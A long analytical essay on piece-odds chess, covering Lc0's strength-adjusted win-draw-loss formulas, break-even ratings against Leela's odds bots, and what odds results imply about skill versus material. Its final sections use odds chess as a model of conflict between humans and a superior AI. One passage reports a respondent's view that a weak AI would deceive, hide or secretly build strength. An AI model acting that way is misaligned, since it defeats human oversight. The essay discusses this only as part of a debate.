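The engine Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, has an explicit setting for the players' strength. Since July 2019, its neural networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains why its developers wanted more than an evaluation in pawns. Going from 0 to 1 pawn ahead usually leaves a position the opponent can hold, going from 1 to 2 usually makes it winning, and going from 10 to 11 makes no difference.

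Version 0.30 of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) lets users adjust its win, draw and loss predictions to the players' strength, as *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes. The user enters a rating, and Lc0 lowers the predicted chance of a win or loss in balanced positions for accurate players and raises it for inaccurate ones. The ratings refer to rapid or blitz games, and the developers suggest adding 50 points for every doubling of the thinking time.

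The calculation starts from the network's own W and L. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, gives the formula for the spread in squared form. Without the square, it is

s = 2 / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1))

which follows from the two logistic curves above. ChessEngineLab, in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, learned the formula from one of Lc0's developers and uses it to measure how easily either side can go wrong in a position. Solving the same curves for the advantage gives

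μ = (ln(1/L − 1) − ln(1/W − 1)) / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1))

On this scale, +1.00 again means a 50% chance of winning. Removing one of White's centre pawns from the starting position changes the evaluation by about 1.00.

To see what a change of strength does, keep μ fixed and change s. A user can set the strength through a rating or through a target draw rate. If equal players draw a share d of their games from a balanced position, then W and L are both (1 − d)/2, and the formula for the spread becomes

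s = 1 / ln((1 + d)/(1 − d))

Players rated 1700 draw about 27% of their games with each other, which gives ln(1.27/0.73) = 0.554 and a spread of 1.81. Players rated 2600 draw about 60%, which gives ln(1.6/0.4) = 1.386 and a spread of 0.72.

At 1700, a player with an advantage of +3.00 wins 75% of the time and loses 10%, for a score of 83%, or 271 rating points. At 2600, a player with that advantage wins 94% and loses 0.4%, for a score of 97%, or 596 points. The table also includes two smaller advantages and Stockfish's own spread of 0.199.

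| Advantage | Players rated 1700 | Players rated 2600 | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 45 | 79 | 26 |
| +1.00 | 89 | 165 | 191 |
| +3.00 | 271 | 596 | about 1,860 |

As in the noise model, the value of the smallest advantage rises and then falls, while the value of the largest keeps rising. This pattern follows from the formulas, so the table shows predictions, not measurements.

For players rated 2600, the predictions are higher than jk_182's results for grandmasters, who scored the equivalent of 131 rating points at +1 and slightly less than 393 at +3. However, jk_182's evaluations may use a different scale. If one of his pawns equals 0.8 on Lc0's scale, the formulas give 129 and 457 points. The first figure fits well, but the second is still too high, perhaps because even grandmasters occasionally blunder in ways that a logistic curve with a single spread doesn't allow for.

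The ratings that users enter are approximate as well. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.31 of the engine (Lc0) updated its internal Elo model to bring it closer to human ratings. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, Sadler found that another input, the draw rate a network predicts for the starting position, also depends on the version. The general recommendation was 58%, but the best value for his network was 63%. Lc0's developer says the difference has little effect.

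Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* defines a second setting, contempt, as a simulated Elo advantage of one player over the other. For knight-odds games, the developers suggested a strength of 2700 and a contempt of 250, whereas Leela Chess Zero used a strength of 3600 in a championship against other engines.

According to the formulas, a lower strength setting can help the side that gives odds because it widens the differences in expected score between that side's moves. With Stockfish's spread, improving a position from −3.00 to −2.50 raises the expected score from 0.002% to 0.03%, so all moves look almost equally bad. With the spread for players rated 2600, the same improvement raises the score from 3.1% to 5.9%, so the engine can much more clearly pick out the move that makes the game harder for its opponent.

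## Matches between superhuman engines and humans at piece odds

The best engines can now start a knight down against a grandmaster and still win a blitz match. Volunteers from the Leela Chess Zero project run several bots on Lichess that give human players piece odds, and by December 2025 these bots had played a million games. Their results show roughly how strong a human has to be to break even at each handicap. The value of each handicap in rating points is harder to determine, because nobody knows what rating Leela would have in a pool of human players.

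### Break-even ratings

Kaufman runs the main bots on his home computers and tunes their settings. The table shows his estimates of the rating at which a human scores 50%. The blitz estimates, mostly from March 2025, are Lichess ratings for games of five minutes per player plus three seconds a move (5+3). The classical estimates, from December 2025, are FIDE ratings for games of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The handicap sizes also come from Kaufman, who counts the f-pawn as 1.

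| Handicap | Size in pawns | Lichess blitz | FIDE classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 8 | 2550 | – |
| Two knights | 6 | – | 2000 |
| Queen for the opponent's knight | 5 | 2800 | – |
| Rook | 4 | 3050 | 2400 |
| Knight | 3 | 3200 | 2600 |

Leela plays White in every row. When it plays Black, Kaufman puts the blitz break-even rating 150 points lower at queen odds and 50 points lower at rook odds. Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131 when Kaufman made these estimates, so Kaufman expected even Carlsen to lose a 5+3 match at knight odds.

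The classical estimates draw on an event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, where 19 players competed for prize money. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot had 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses at rook odds against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166. Its performance rating was 2321, with a standard error of nearly 60 points.

Kaufman's estimate of 2400 is higher, probably because he thought the field was underrated. Twelve of the 17 players who received a rook were between 12 and 23 years old. Leela also had a performance rating of 2417 against the titled players. Kaufman explains that Leela plays as if its opponent is strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. But the titled players played only 17 games at rook odds, so the difference could also be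 due to chance.

The other two classical estimates rest on much less evidence. In five games at two-knight odds, Leela's performance rating was only 1743, but three of those games were against underrated juniors, and Kaufman suspects the true figure for established adults is closer to 2000. Leela won both games at knight odds, one of them against an International Master rated 2463. These results are consistent with a break-even rating of 2600, but two games are too few to establish it.

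Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) is the source of the queen-for-knight estimate. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against this bot. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at 3+1, and the bot performed at about 2860 on the Lichess scale. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz, won the prize and scored 20 to 14 in total. The next best score was 25 to 32. Kaufman settled on 2800 as a fair rating for the bot because most people play it at slightly slower time limits.

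### The whole gap and the next pawn

To calculate the value of a whole handicap, we must assume a rating for Leela, because people almost never score against it in normal games. Its developers set its strength to 3300 in the first knight-odds bot, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), but they did not measure that figure. Ratings on engine lists exceed 3600. Combining 3300 and 3600 with the classical break-even ratings gives the following values.

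| Assumed rating of Leela | Knight | Rook | Two knights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3300 | 700 (233 per pawn) | 900 (225) | 1,300 (217) |
| 3600 | 1,000 (333 per pawn) | 1,200 (300) | 1,600 (267) |

Neither figure allows for the conditions in Jerusalem, where Leela moved at blitz speed and one computer played up to 12 games at once.

Comparing neighbouring handicaps avoids the problem, because Leela's own rating cancels out. In blitz, going from queen odds to rook odds raises the break-even rating by 500 points and shrinks the handicap by four pawns, or 125 points per pawn. Going from rook odds to knight odds raises it by 150 points and shrinks the handicap by one pawn. In classical games, the steps from two knights to a rook and from a rook to a knight are each worth 200 points per pawn.

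Leela's rating would have to be as low as 3200 for every pawn of handicap, including the first, to be worth 200 points. If Leela is stronger than that, the first three pawns are worth more on average than the next three. That would fit the noise model, since the players who break even against Leela at larger handicaps are weaker.

Even so, 125 to 200 points per pawn is low for players of this strength, since Labelle's curve gives 308 at a rating of 2500. The shorter time limit accounts for some of the difference in blitz. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the bot's performance was about 250 points lower on the FIDE classical scale than on the Lichess blitz scale. If we subtract 250 points from the blitz ratings and halve the curve's values, as Kaufman's rule for blitz suggests, the curve predicts about 160 points per pawn between queen and rook odds and 220 between rook and knight odds,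 still more than the observed 125 and 150.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, has played Leela at both knight and rook odds. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura scored 2 points in 16 games at 3+2 with an extra knight, equivalent to being 338 rating points weaker than Leela at those odds. With an extra rook, he scored 4.5 points in 14 games, equivalent to being 130 points weaker (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). The larger handicap was therefore worth 208 points more to him. However, he had White in eight of the rook-odds games and in none of the knight-odds games.

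The Leela team values the choice of colour at about 100 points in odds games. Allowing for this reduces the difference to about 150 points, the same as Kaufman's blitz estimate for this step. With so few games, the standard error is about 130 points, so the close agreement is partly luck. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

Some other estimates give a much larger rating difference between a knight and a rook. In the 2025 discussion *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Blass asked how large a handicap engines could give top humans in classical chess. Ajedrecista replied with figures from the chess program Aquarium, which values a missing knight at 800 rating points and a missing rook at 1,250. The knight figure is within the range calculated above, but the 450-point difference between the two pieces is more than twice Kaufman's.

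As with Kaufman's earlier estimates, the points per pawn depend on the piece values used. Kaufman (2020), in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight*, valued a knight at about four pawns in the opening, but he now counts it as three. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* values a rook at 4.6 pawns and a knight at 3, a difference of 1.6 pawns. On that scale, the 150 and 200 points work out to 94 and 125 points per pawn.

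The reasoning here is also somewhat circular. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman presents his piece values as a finding from the odds games. If he moved the rook's value closer to the knight's because their break-even ratings were close, then dividing the rating gap by the difference in pawns will give a reasonable-looking number whatever a pawn is truly worth in rating points.

The performance ratings from Jerusalem give a higher value per pawn than Kaufman's rounded estimates. The gap between 2321 at rook odds and 1743 at two-knight odds is 578 points, or 289 per pawn. Kaufman's lower figure of 200 depends on his corrections for underrated juniors, which are reasonable.

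The Piece Odds Challenge gives an even lower value, roughly 70 rating points per point of material. Its handicaps go up to a queen and two rooks, about 18 points of material on its scale. A low value is expected at handicaps that large, because the players who need them are far weaker than masters.

### Knight odds since 2008

The break-even rating at knight odds has risen by several hundred points since 2008, although the handicap hasn't changed. The last column converts the engine's score into rating points, so a positive number means the engine was still stronger without its knight.

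| Year | Engine | Opponent | Time limit | Engine's score | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Rybka | John Meyer, rated 2284 | 30+30 | 0 of 4 | – |
| 2020 | Komodo | Grandmaster David Smerdon | 15+10 | 1 of 6 | −280 |
| By 2022 | Komodo Dragon | Three grandmasters | Rapid | 7 of 21 | −120 |
| 2024 | Leela | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15+10 | 15 of 18 | +280 |
| 2025 | Leela | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3.5 of 8 | −44 |

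After Meyer's win, Kaufman (2008) thought in *Rybka vs Meyer* that a knight would be a fair handicap for a typical Candidate Master, rated around 2200. In *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (modolief, 2022), Kaufman put Rybka's rating on a human scale at about 2970. This was Benjamin's rating of about 2600, plus 338 points for Rybka's 7–1 win by normal scoring and an allowance for the colours. If 2200 was the break-even rating, the knight was worth about 770 points in 2008.

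Twelve years later, Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 at knight odds. In *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, Doggers quotes Kaufman as saying that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster in rapid chess. Smerdon recounts in *Knight Slays Dragon* that Komodo's only win came after he gave back the extra knight almost immediately.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela scored 15 out of 18 against Lenderman in 2024 at the same time limit. Smerdon had scored the same percentage against Komodo. If the two grandmasters were equally strong, the engine side had gained 560 rating points at knight odds in four years. The standard error is about 210 points, and the match with Lenderman was unofficial, but a gain this large is unlikely to be chance alone.

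Kaufman (2022) estimates in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match* that a player rated 2500 was at least 100 points stronger than a 2500 player had been 20 years earlier. Comparing break-even ratings from 2008 and 2025 therefore slightly understates how much engines have improved at knight odds.

### General strength and odds play

General playing strength explains little of the change. Kaufman recalls that around 2015, the best engines could barely give a knight to players rated 2100 in classical games. That is no better than his 2008 estimate of 2200 for Rybka, although engines had become much stronger in normal chess. If both figures are roughly right, the knight's rating value must have risen about as fast as the engines' ratings.

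The noise model explains how this could happen. An engine that makes no errors breaks even at knight odds against a player whose errors lose the equivalent of about three pawns in an average game. An engine already close to perfect can't raise the break-even rating much by playing more accurately. To raise it further, the engine has to set difficult problems so that its opponents lose more through errors.

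Ordinary engines aren't designed to look for such moves. Ansari (2008) noted in *Rybka (without Nb1) vs FM Meyer (ELO 2280) 0-3 (PGN)!* that Rybka repeated moves when it was behind and became predictable. Blass explains more generally in Kaufman (2024), *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, that other engines will give up a rook to stop a checkmate that a human opponent might have missed, which turns a difficult position into an easy one.

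Testers had long used contempt settings to discourage this. Kaufman set a high contempt value when Rybka gave Meyer's brother a smaller handicap in 2008, and in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match* (2020) he planned a value between 100 and 250 for Komodo. The first Leela bot also relied on contempt, with simulated strengths of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for its opponent. When the bot's developers released it in November 2023, they estimated that it performed at about 2600 in 5+3 games. Grandmaster David Navara beat this version 7–3 in blitz in March 2024.

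The next large gains came from neural networks trained for odds games. Kaufman and his colleagues had Leela play without a piece against networks that imitate humans, and trained each new network on 100,000 to 500,000 games. According to one of the developers, Leela and its opponent never switched colours, so the new network learned how to give odds from one side's moves and how humans play from the other's.

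At first, longer searches could undo this training. If the search looked too far ahead, it found the best reply to each trick and Leela went back to ordinary moves, so the developers limited the search. In February 2025, they added "search contempt", which keeps the predictions for the opponent's moves fixed during the search, so they still include human mistakes even if the search has found a perfect defence.

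Kaufman's March 2025 estimate for 5+3 games at knight odds was 3200, 600 points above the developers' first estimate 16 months earlier. The engine's normal playing strength can't have risen nearly as much, and by 2025 it wasn't the strongest engine. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, lists six Top Chess Engine Championship finals that it lost, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each. Most of the 600 points must therefore come from better odds play, although the first estimate was only rough.

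If Leela's rating in normal games stayed at 3600, each rating point it gained by learning to play better without a knight would lower the knight's value by one point. Kaufman reports that the odds bots are far better than ordinary engines at giving odds to human-like bots, and that a human-like bot does about as well as a person of equal strength in normal chess. Testers could therefore measure the effect of odds training without recruiting grandmasters, by having an ordinary engine and an odds bot each give the same piece to the same human-like bot.

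### Time limits

Leela usually takes a second or two per move whatever the time limit is, so a longer limit mainly helps the human. In December 2024, grandmaster Awonder Liang, rated 2687, played Leela at knight odds at several time limits. In ten games at 3+2, Liang drew four and lost six, which is equivalent to a deficit of 241 rating points. In the four slower games, he won one and drew three, equivalent to a lead of 89 points. The two results differ by 330 points, though the second is based on only four games.

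Kaufman thinks Nakamura would break even at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Since Nakamura's score at 3+2 corresponded to a deficit of 338 points, the extra time would have to be worth that much. Another contributor to Kaufman's discussion thought this was far too large. Liang's results suggest a gain that large is possible, perhaps because a player who starts a knight ahead can use extra time to avoid the few mistakes that would lose the extra piece.

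One extra second per move helped the human players in the queen-for-knight challenge. The bot's performance was over 100 points higher at the faster time limits than at 3+1. Beating it usually took more than 70 moves, so the extra second gave a player more than a minute on top of the initial three. Some of the players' improvement at 3+1 may have come from practice, because most of them had started with the faster games.

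Whittington (2026), *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz results prove nothing because players overlook simple things with so little time. Kaufman replied that a bot's performance would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He also compared a strong grandmaster with three minutes plus one second a move to an ordinary 2200 player with 30 minutes plus ten seconds a move. Blitz results are still valid for measuring a handicap's value in blitz, but combining a blitz break-even rating with an engine rating from slower games would greatly understate the handicap's rating value.

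### Problems with the data

Ordinary games against the odds bots on Lichess are unrated, so players have little to lose by experimenting or giving up. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots human wins by handicap, time limit and rating. Its author suspects that the results make Leela look too strong, because people who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a larger handicap, while those who keep losing continue to try. Players also copy Leela's fast pace and don't use all their time. A commenter added that people may resign sooner than usual because they can start another game immediately.

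*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win against the knight-odds bot by a player who had sworn never to play it again after an earlier victory. Another player, with a blitz rating of about 2470, played about 70 games at queen odds and stopped once their score had passed 50%. That score is close to what Kaufman's estimate of 2550 would predict, but it is biased upward because the player chose when to stop. The combined results for all players are biased downward, because successful players leave and the others continue.

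In March 2026, Kaufman offered another $300 to the first player to have at least ten wins and more points than the two-knights bot. An evenly matched player who kept playing would almost certainly be ahead at some point, so winning the prize wouldn't prove that the player was stronger than the bot.

The data include too few strong players to estimate break-even ratings reliably at small handicaps. The LessWrong author fitted logistic curves to the results, but for the smallest handicaps had to extend them beyond the ratings of nearly all the players. The author guessed that the estimates were also a couple of hundred points too high because of the biases in who plays and how. At larger handicaps, one person can distort the results. A spike in the data for a missing queen and two rooks came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

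Top players' results come from short sessions. Before Nakamura's match, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same knight-odds bot. That score converts to a deficit of 552 rating points, compared with 338 for Nakamura's 12.5%. Both scores are so far from 50% that a few more draws would change the estimated deficits considerably.

The choice of rating pool matters even more. Kaufman calculated the queen-for-knight bot's performance at 3+1 as 2582 in FIDE blitz ratings, 2614 in FIDE classical, 2860 in Lichess blitz and 3036 in Chess.com blitz. Taking the engine's rating from one pool and the break-even rating from another could therefore change the apparent value of a handicap by more than 400 points.

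These problems affect the differences between neighbouring handicaps less. If players' habits raise the break-even rating by 200 points at both rook and knight odds, the gap between the two stays the same. But the handicaps attract different players, and the developers haven't improved all the bots equally. The queen-for-knight bot, for example, used a network trained for rook odds. With its estimated rating of 2800, the step from queen odds works out to 83 points per pawn and the step to rook odds to 250. This contrast probably reflects differences between the bots and the dates of the estimates more than the value of a pawn.

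## What the estimates imply for skill far above human level

A large handicap decides more games when both players become stronger, but if only the odds-giver becomes stronger, that player can overcome a larger one. Discussions of how far skill can make up for missing material often confuse these two effects, because the first makes material look more important and the second makes it look less so. Both effects can be real, and the second can be calculated from the first.

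On Labelle's curve, a three-pawn advantage is worth 347 rating points between two 1500 players, so the player who has it scores 88%. Between two 2400 players it is worth 839 points, and the score is over 99%. If the receiver stays at 1500 and only the giver improves, the value of a pawn keeps rising, so each additional pawn of handicap requires a larger rating gain than the one before.

### Adding up the pawns

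If A can give B a pawn in an even game, and B can give C a pawn, then A should be able to give C two pawns. This assumes that handicaps add up, which is only roughly true. With enough players in between, one can add up the fraction of a pawn that each rating point is worth, from the receiver's rating R1 to the giver's rating R2. On the curve in the *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, each rating point is worth 1 / (26.59 × e^(R/1020)) pawns, and the total is

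pawns = 38.4 × (e^(−R1/1020) − e^(−R2/1020))

where 38.4 is 1020 divided by 26.59. As R2 grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 38.4 × e^(−R1/1020). This limit equals 1020 divided by the value of a pawn at the receiver's rating. A pawn is worth 116 points at 1500, which gives a limit of 8.8 pawns.

| Receiver's rating | Giver rated 2800 | Giver rated 3600 | Giver of unlimited skill |
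|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 11.9 pawns | 13.3 | 14.4 |
| 1500 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 2000 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 2400 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

A player rated 707 points above the opponent can give half of the maximum handicap, and another 707 points adds half of what remains. By this calculation, even a perfect player could give a 1500 player little more than queen odds, and could not give rook odds to a 2400 player.

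In the noise model, a 2400 player would lose an average of 3.6 pawns per game through errors. An opponent giving a larger handicap than that could make up for it only by causing the 2400 player to play worse than usual.

### The limit depends on the curve

The total handicap can grow without limit even when a pawn's value rises with rating. For example, if the value is c × R, the total between ratings R1 and R2 is (1/c) × ln(R2/R1) pawns, which grows slowly as R2 rises. The table compares four rules for a receiver rated 2400. All four value a pawn at 189 points at a rating of 2000, matching Labelle's curve.

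| How the value of a pawn changes | Giver rated 3600 | Giver rated 4000 | Giver of unlimited rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 6.3 pawns | 8.5 | No limit |
| In proportion to rating | 4.3 | 5.4 | No limit |
| In proportion to rating squared | 2.9 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Exponentially (Labelle) | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The squared rule has the same shape as Kaufman's 2019 rule of thumb. Its limit is more than twice as high as Labelle's, although the two rules differ by only 0.4 pawns for a giver rated 3600. Most of the difference between the limits comes from ratings no player has reached, where there are no games to test either rule.

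If there is a highest possible rating, any of these rules would limit the handicap a player could give. Kaufman estimates that perfect play would rate 4000 on the Chess.com scale. If 4000 were also the maximum on the scale used here, the proportional rule would limit the handicap against a 2400 player to 5.4 pawns.

The European Go Federation's rating formula places the top of its scale at 13 dan, so a 1 dan player could receive at most 12 stones from a perfect player. The federation assumed this maximum rather than measuring it. The maximum agrees with the estimates Labelle cites, most of which put perfect play three ranks above the top professionals.

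KataGo may have reached that level already. A contributor to *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a discussion on LessWrong, reported that KataGo on consumer hardware can give the world's best players three or four stones (2.5 to 3.5 free moves) and have an even game. This is one person's account, but if it is right, either KataGo is almost perfect or the estimates of perfect play were too low.

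### Leela's results and the limit

Leela Chess Zero's classical games can test the chess limit. The next table compares Kaufman's break-even estimates from Leela with the largest handicaps that Labelle's curve allows.

| Handicap | Size in pawns | Break-even FIDE rating | Curve, giver rated 3600 | Curve, unlimited skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 2600 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Rook | 4 or slightly more | 2400 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
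| Two knights | 6 | 2000 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

In all three cases, Leela gives away at least as much as the curve implies a perfect player could, but only the rook estimate is based on more than a handful of games.

Blitz gives a similar result. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that in five-minute games at queen odds, a typical player rated 2400 FIDE should come out ahead of Leela and a typical 2300 player should come out behind. For a 2350 player, the curve's limit is 3.8 pawns. Doubling it, as Kaufman's rule for three-minute blitz suggests, gives 7.7 pawns, slightly less than his value of 8 for a queen. For a giver rated 3600, the doubled figure is only 5.4.

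### Why the curve forecast too little

Labelle's curve, which is based mostly on human games, raises the value of a pawn from 280 rating points at 2400 to about 907 at 3600. Stockfish's knight-odds matches had already suggested that this rise is too steep. The proportional rule fits the Leela estimates much better. If Leela is rated 3600, the rule predicts handicaps of 3.4, 4.3 and 6.2 pawns for the three break-even ratings, close to the actual 3, 4 and 6. But a constant 200 points per pawn fits just as well if Leela is rated 3200, so three rounded estimates and an assumed engine rating aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve.

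Mismatched units could explain part of the gap. Kaufman valued a rook at 3.70 pawns in 2024 and at about 4 a year later. If we use the smaller value, and Leela's measured performance of 2321 at rook odds instead of his rounded estimate of 2400, the result falls just inside the limit, but Leela would still need a rating of about 5200. For a Leela rated 3600, the curve predicts a break-even opponent rated about 2115. FIDE ratings would have to be wrong by 200 points or more to account for the difference, and the many underrated juniors in the Jerusalem event make that difference larger.

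The main explanation is probably that Leela's odds bots try to induce human mistakes, whereas the calculation describes the giver only by R2, a rating for normal chess. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), the February 2025 change to Leela's search by itself raised the odds bots' rating against humans online by about 150 points.

The total gain at queen odds was much larger. In early 2024, the *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated Leela's Lichess rapid performance at full queen odds to be around 1800. A year later, Kaufman estimated 2550 for blitz, although the faster games account for some of the increase.

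The human players' accuracy in Jerusalem shows that the giver can lead the receiver into more errors. Kaufman checked Lichess's accuracy scores, which measure how closely a player's moves match an engine's choices. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. He found that the players seldom lost through obvious blunders. Leela kept the positions so complicated that they eventually missed something, because of the complexity or because they were short of time.

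The limit for a 2400 player therefore depends on which opponent gives the odds, and nobody knows how much further a better-trained engine could raise it.

Receivers can adapt too. In the thread where Kaufman reported Nakamura's match at rook odds, a player rated 2082 on Lichess posted three blitz draws against the same bot. In each game, he closed the position with his pawns and moved his pieces back and forth until the position repeated. Blass expects top players who break even at some handicap to learn from the games and do better in a rematch. If so, part of Leela's advantage comes from opponents' unfamiliarity, and the break-even rating could fall as people practise.

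### An amateur against Stockfish

Both people who worry about advanced AI and people who think the worry is exaggerated have used odds chess as a small model of a conflict between intelligence and resources. The best-known example is *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a LessWrong post whose author, with an estimated FIDE rating of about 1100, played Stockfish 14 (estimated rating 3549) at several handicaps.

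| Extra material | Author's result |
|---|---|
| Knight | Lost every game |
| Rook | About one win in 50 games |
| Two bishops | About 50% |
| Queen | Nine wins in ten games |

The author avoided complicated tactics and exchanged pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, the author began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make the count 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps. The extra rook helped much less because it stayed shut in the corner for most of the game.

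The post was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight, since one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. The author objected that the same reasoning would predict a win for Stockfish at queen odds. However intelligent one side is, some disadvantage in resources will be too large for it to overcome. People who discover a hostile AI early might have an advantage that large, and might also have the help of a less intelligent AI that they can control.

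Labelle's curve predicts that an 1100 player would need an advantage of 11.9 pawns, more than a queen and a knight, for an even game against Stockfish. But two bishops, about 7 pawns on Kaufman's scale, were enough. Stockfish therefore gave away much less than predicted, while Leela gave away more, although both are far stronger than any human at normal chess. The 1100 rating is an uncertain conversion from the author's online ratings, but another commenter's conversion was even lower, which would widen the gap.

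Several people had anticipated this in their replies, pointing out that Stockfish doesn't play for human mistakes and that its developers tuned it for games that start with equal material. Others noted that strong human players give odds much more cleverly. By one account, Nakamura reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com while sacrificing his queen in every game, though sacrificing the queen during a game is somewhat easier than starting without it.

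One contributor wondered whether large collections of online games could be used to build an engine that tricks weaker players in handicap games. Leela's odds bots later did much the same. Kaufman estimates that they break even at queen odds in blitz against players more than 1,000 points stronger than the post's author. A later reviewer concluded that this severely undermined the post's main result. The experiment measured how much material a particular engine could give away without any preparation for handicap play, so it gives only a lower bound on what an engine of that strength could achieve.

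### The case that material eventually outweighs skill

Leela's success raised the break-even handicap, but players still beat the bots when the handicap is large enough. The noise model implies that this will hold for any engine that can't make its opponents' errors grow without limit. One reviewer of the Stockfish experiment thought it too obvious to need testing that anyone with enough advantages can beat a much smarter opponent.

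*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* applies a constant value of 200 rating points per pawn to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's rating is about 3500, so without its queen it should play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. The essay concludes that superintelligence isn't omnipotence. It also points out that AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had played for centuries and found no secret shortcut to victory, and argues that an AGI would likewise have to obey the known laws of physics.

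The prediction about grandmasters was wrong for fast games. Nakamura, who is much stronger than a 2500 player, only drew a match with Leela at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two for the whole game. The prediction may still be right for classical games. Kaufman's estimates fall by 200 points per pawn from rook odds to two-knight odds, and if that trend continues, Leela would break even at queen odds with a player rated about 1600.

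The essay's constant value also favors the engine. It allows a 3500-rated player to give a 2500-rated player a handicap of 5 pawns, compared with 2.1 on Labelle's rising curve. Labelle's curve would better support the argument that material beats skill, but it is further from Leela's results than the constant value is.

### The case that observers underrate skill

In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player named Mr. Humman thinks he has a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. Humman knows about forks, skewers and pawn formations, and can't imagine what else there is to learn. After losing, he blames luck and concedes only that the Master is faster. He then rejects the possibility of greater-than-human intelligence for the same reasons.

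Yudkowsky's story is an argument about how people judge ability, and its weakness is that he invented the evidence. Several readers found Humman too foolish to represent people who disagree with Yudkowsky, though others thought real experts had made similar arguments. But weaker players do have trouble seeing how much better a stronger player is. An 1100 player loses almost every normal game to both a 2400 player and a 3600 engine, and would need handicap games to tell which is stronger.

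The history of odds chess supports Yudkowsky's point better than the parable does. Even Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". His 2024 table implied that a perfect engine couldn't break even with a 2000-rated Chess.com player at queen odds in ten-minute games. A year later, Leela was breaking even at those odds against much stronger players in blitz, although the shorter games make the comparison inexact.

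Today's engines aren't perfect either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position where one side was a couple of pawns ahead but could not break through the other's defences. Stockfish recommended playing into this position as a win, and scored it as a draw only after the author had played through the moves. According to the essay, Leela does no better in such positions. An estimate of the limit based on today's engines therefore leaves out whatever a better player could find.

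People can also overestimate skill. Anyone who bet on Stockfish at queen odds, reasoning that a vastly superior player must win, would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

### From the board to other conflicts

A slope such as 200 rating points per pawn relates rating to material, and neither has an agreed equivalent outside games. Nobody knows how many soldiers, computers or dollars correspond to a queen. The write-up of the Stockfish experiment warned against reading the 30% lead in material as 30% more people, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. A rating scale needs many results between the same players under the same conditions. No such record exists for conflicts between humans and an AI, so neither side can be placed on the horizontal axis of Labelle's curve.

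The rules of chess also remove options that a more capable side with fewer resources would have in a real conflict. A player who starts without a queen must begin the game at once, on an open board, with no allies. One respondent to the experiment argued that an intelligent AI with few resources would avoid an open fight and cooperate, deceive, hide or build up its strength in secret. Another noted that chess players take turns. A program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still makes only one move per turn, but outside chess it could act a thousand times as often.

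These differences favour the more intelligent side, but other differences may not. In the same discussion, one contributor argued that skill matters more in games with more possible moves, so intelligence beyond a low threshold is useless in tic-tac-toe, matters more in chess, and should matter far more in the physical world. Another replied that real events are often chaotic. Even a much better forecaster can hardly predict the weather on a particular day a year from now, so a large advantage in intelligence might make little difference in a single contest and show only over many.

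Comparing chess with Go could test whether skill overcomes larger handicaps in more complex games. But the two games have no common unit of material, so it is not obvious whether three stones in Go are a larger or smaller handicap than a rook in chess. One could compare the rating gap that each handicap offsets, but that depends on ratings for the strongest programs, which are uncertain in both games.

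One lesson about experiments does carry over from odds chess. To learn how large a disadvantage an AI system can overcome, researchers need to test a system trained for that disadvantage against people who have had time to learn its methods. The first Stockfish games met neither condition, and an amateur's nine wins out of ten were weak evidence of how Leela would do without its queen.
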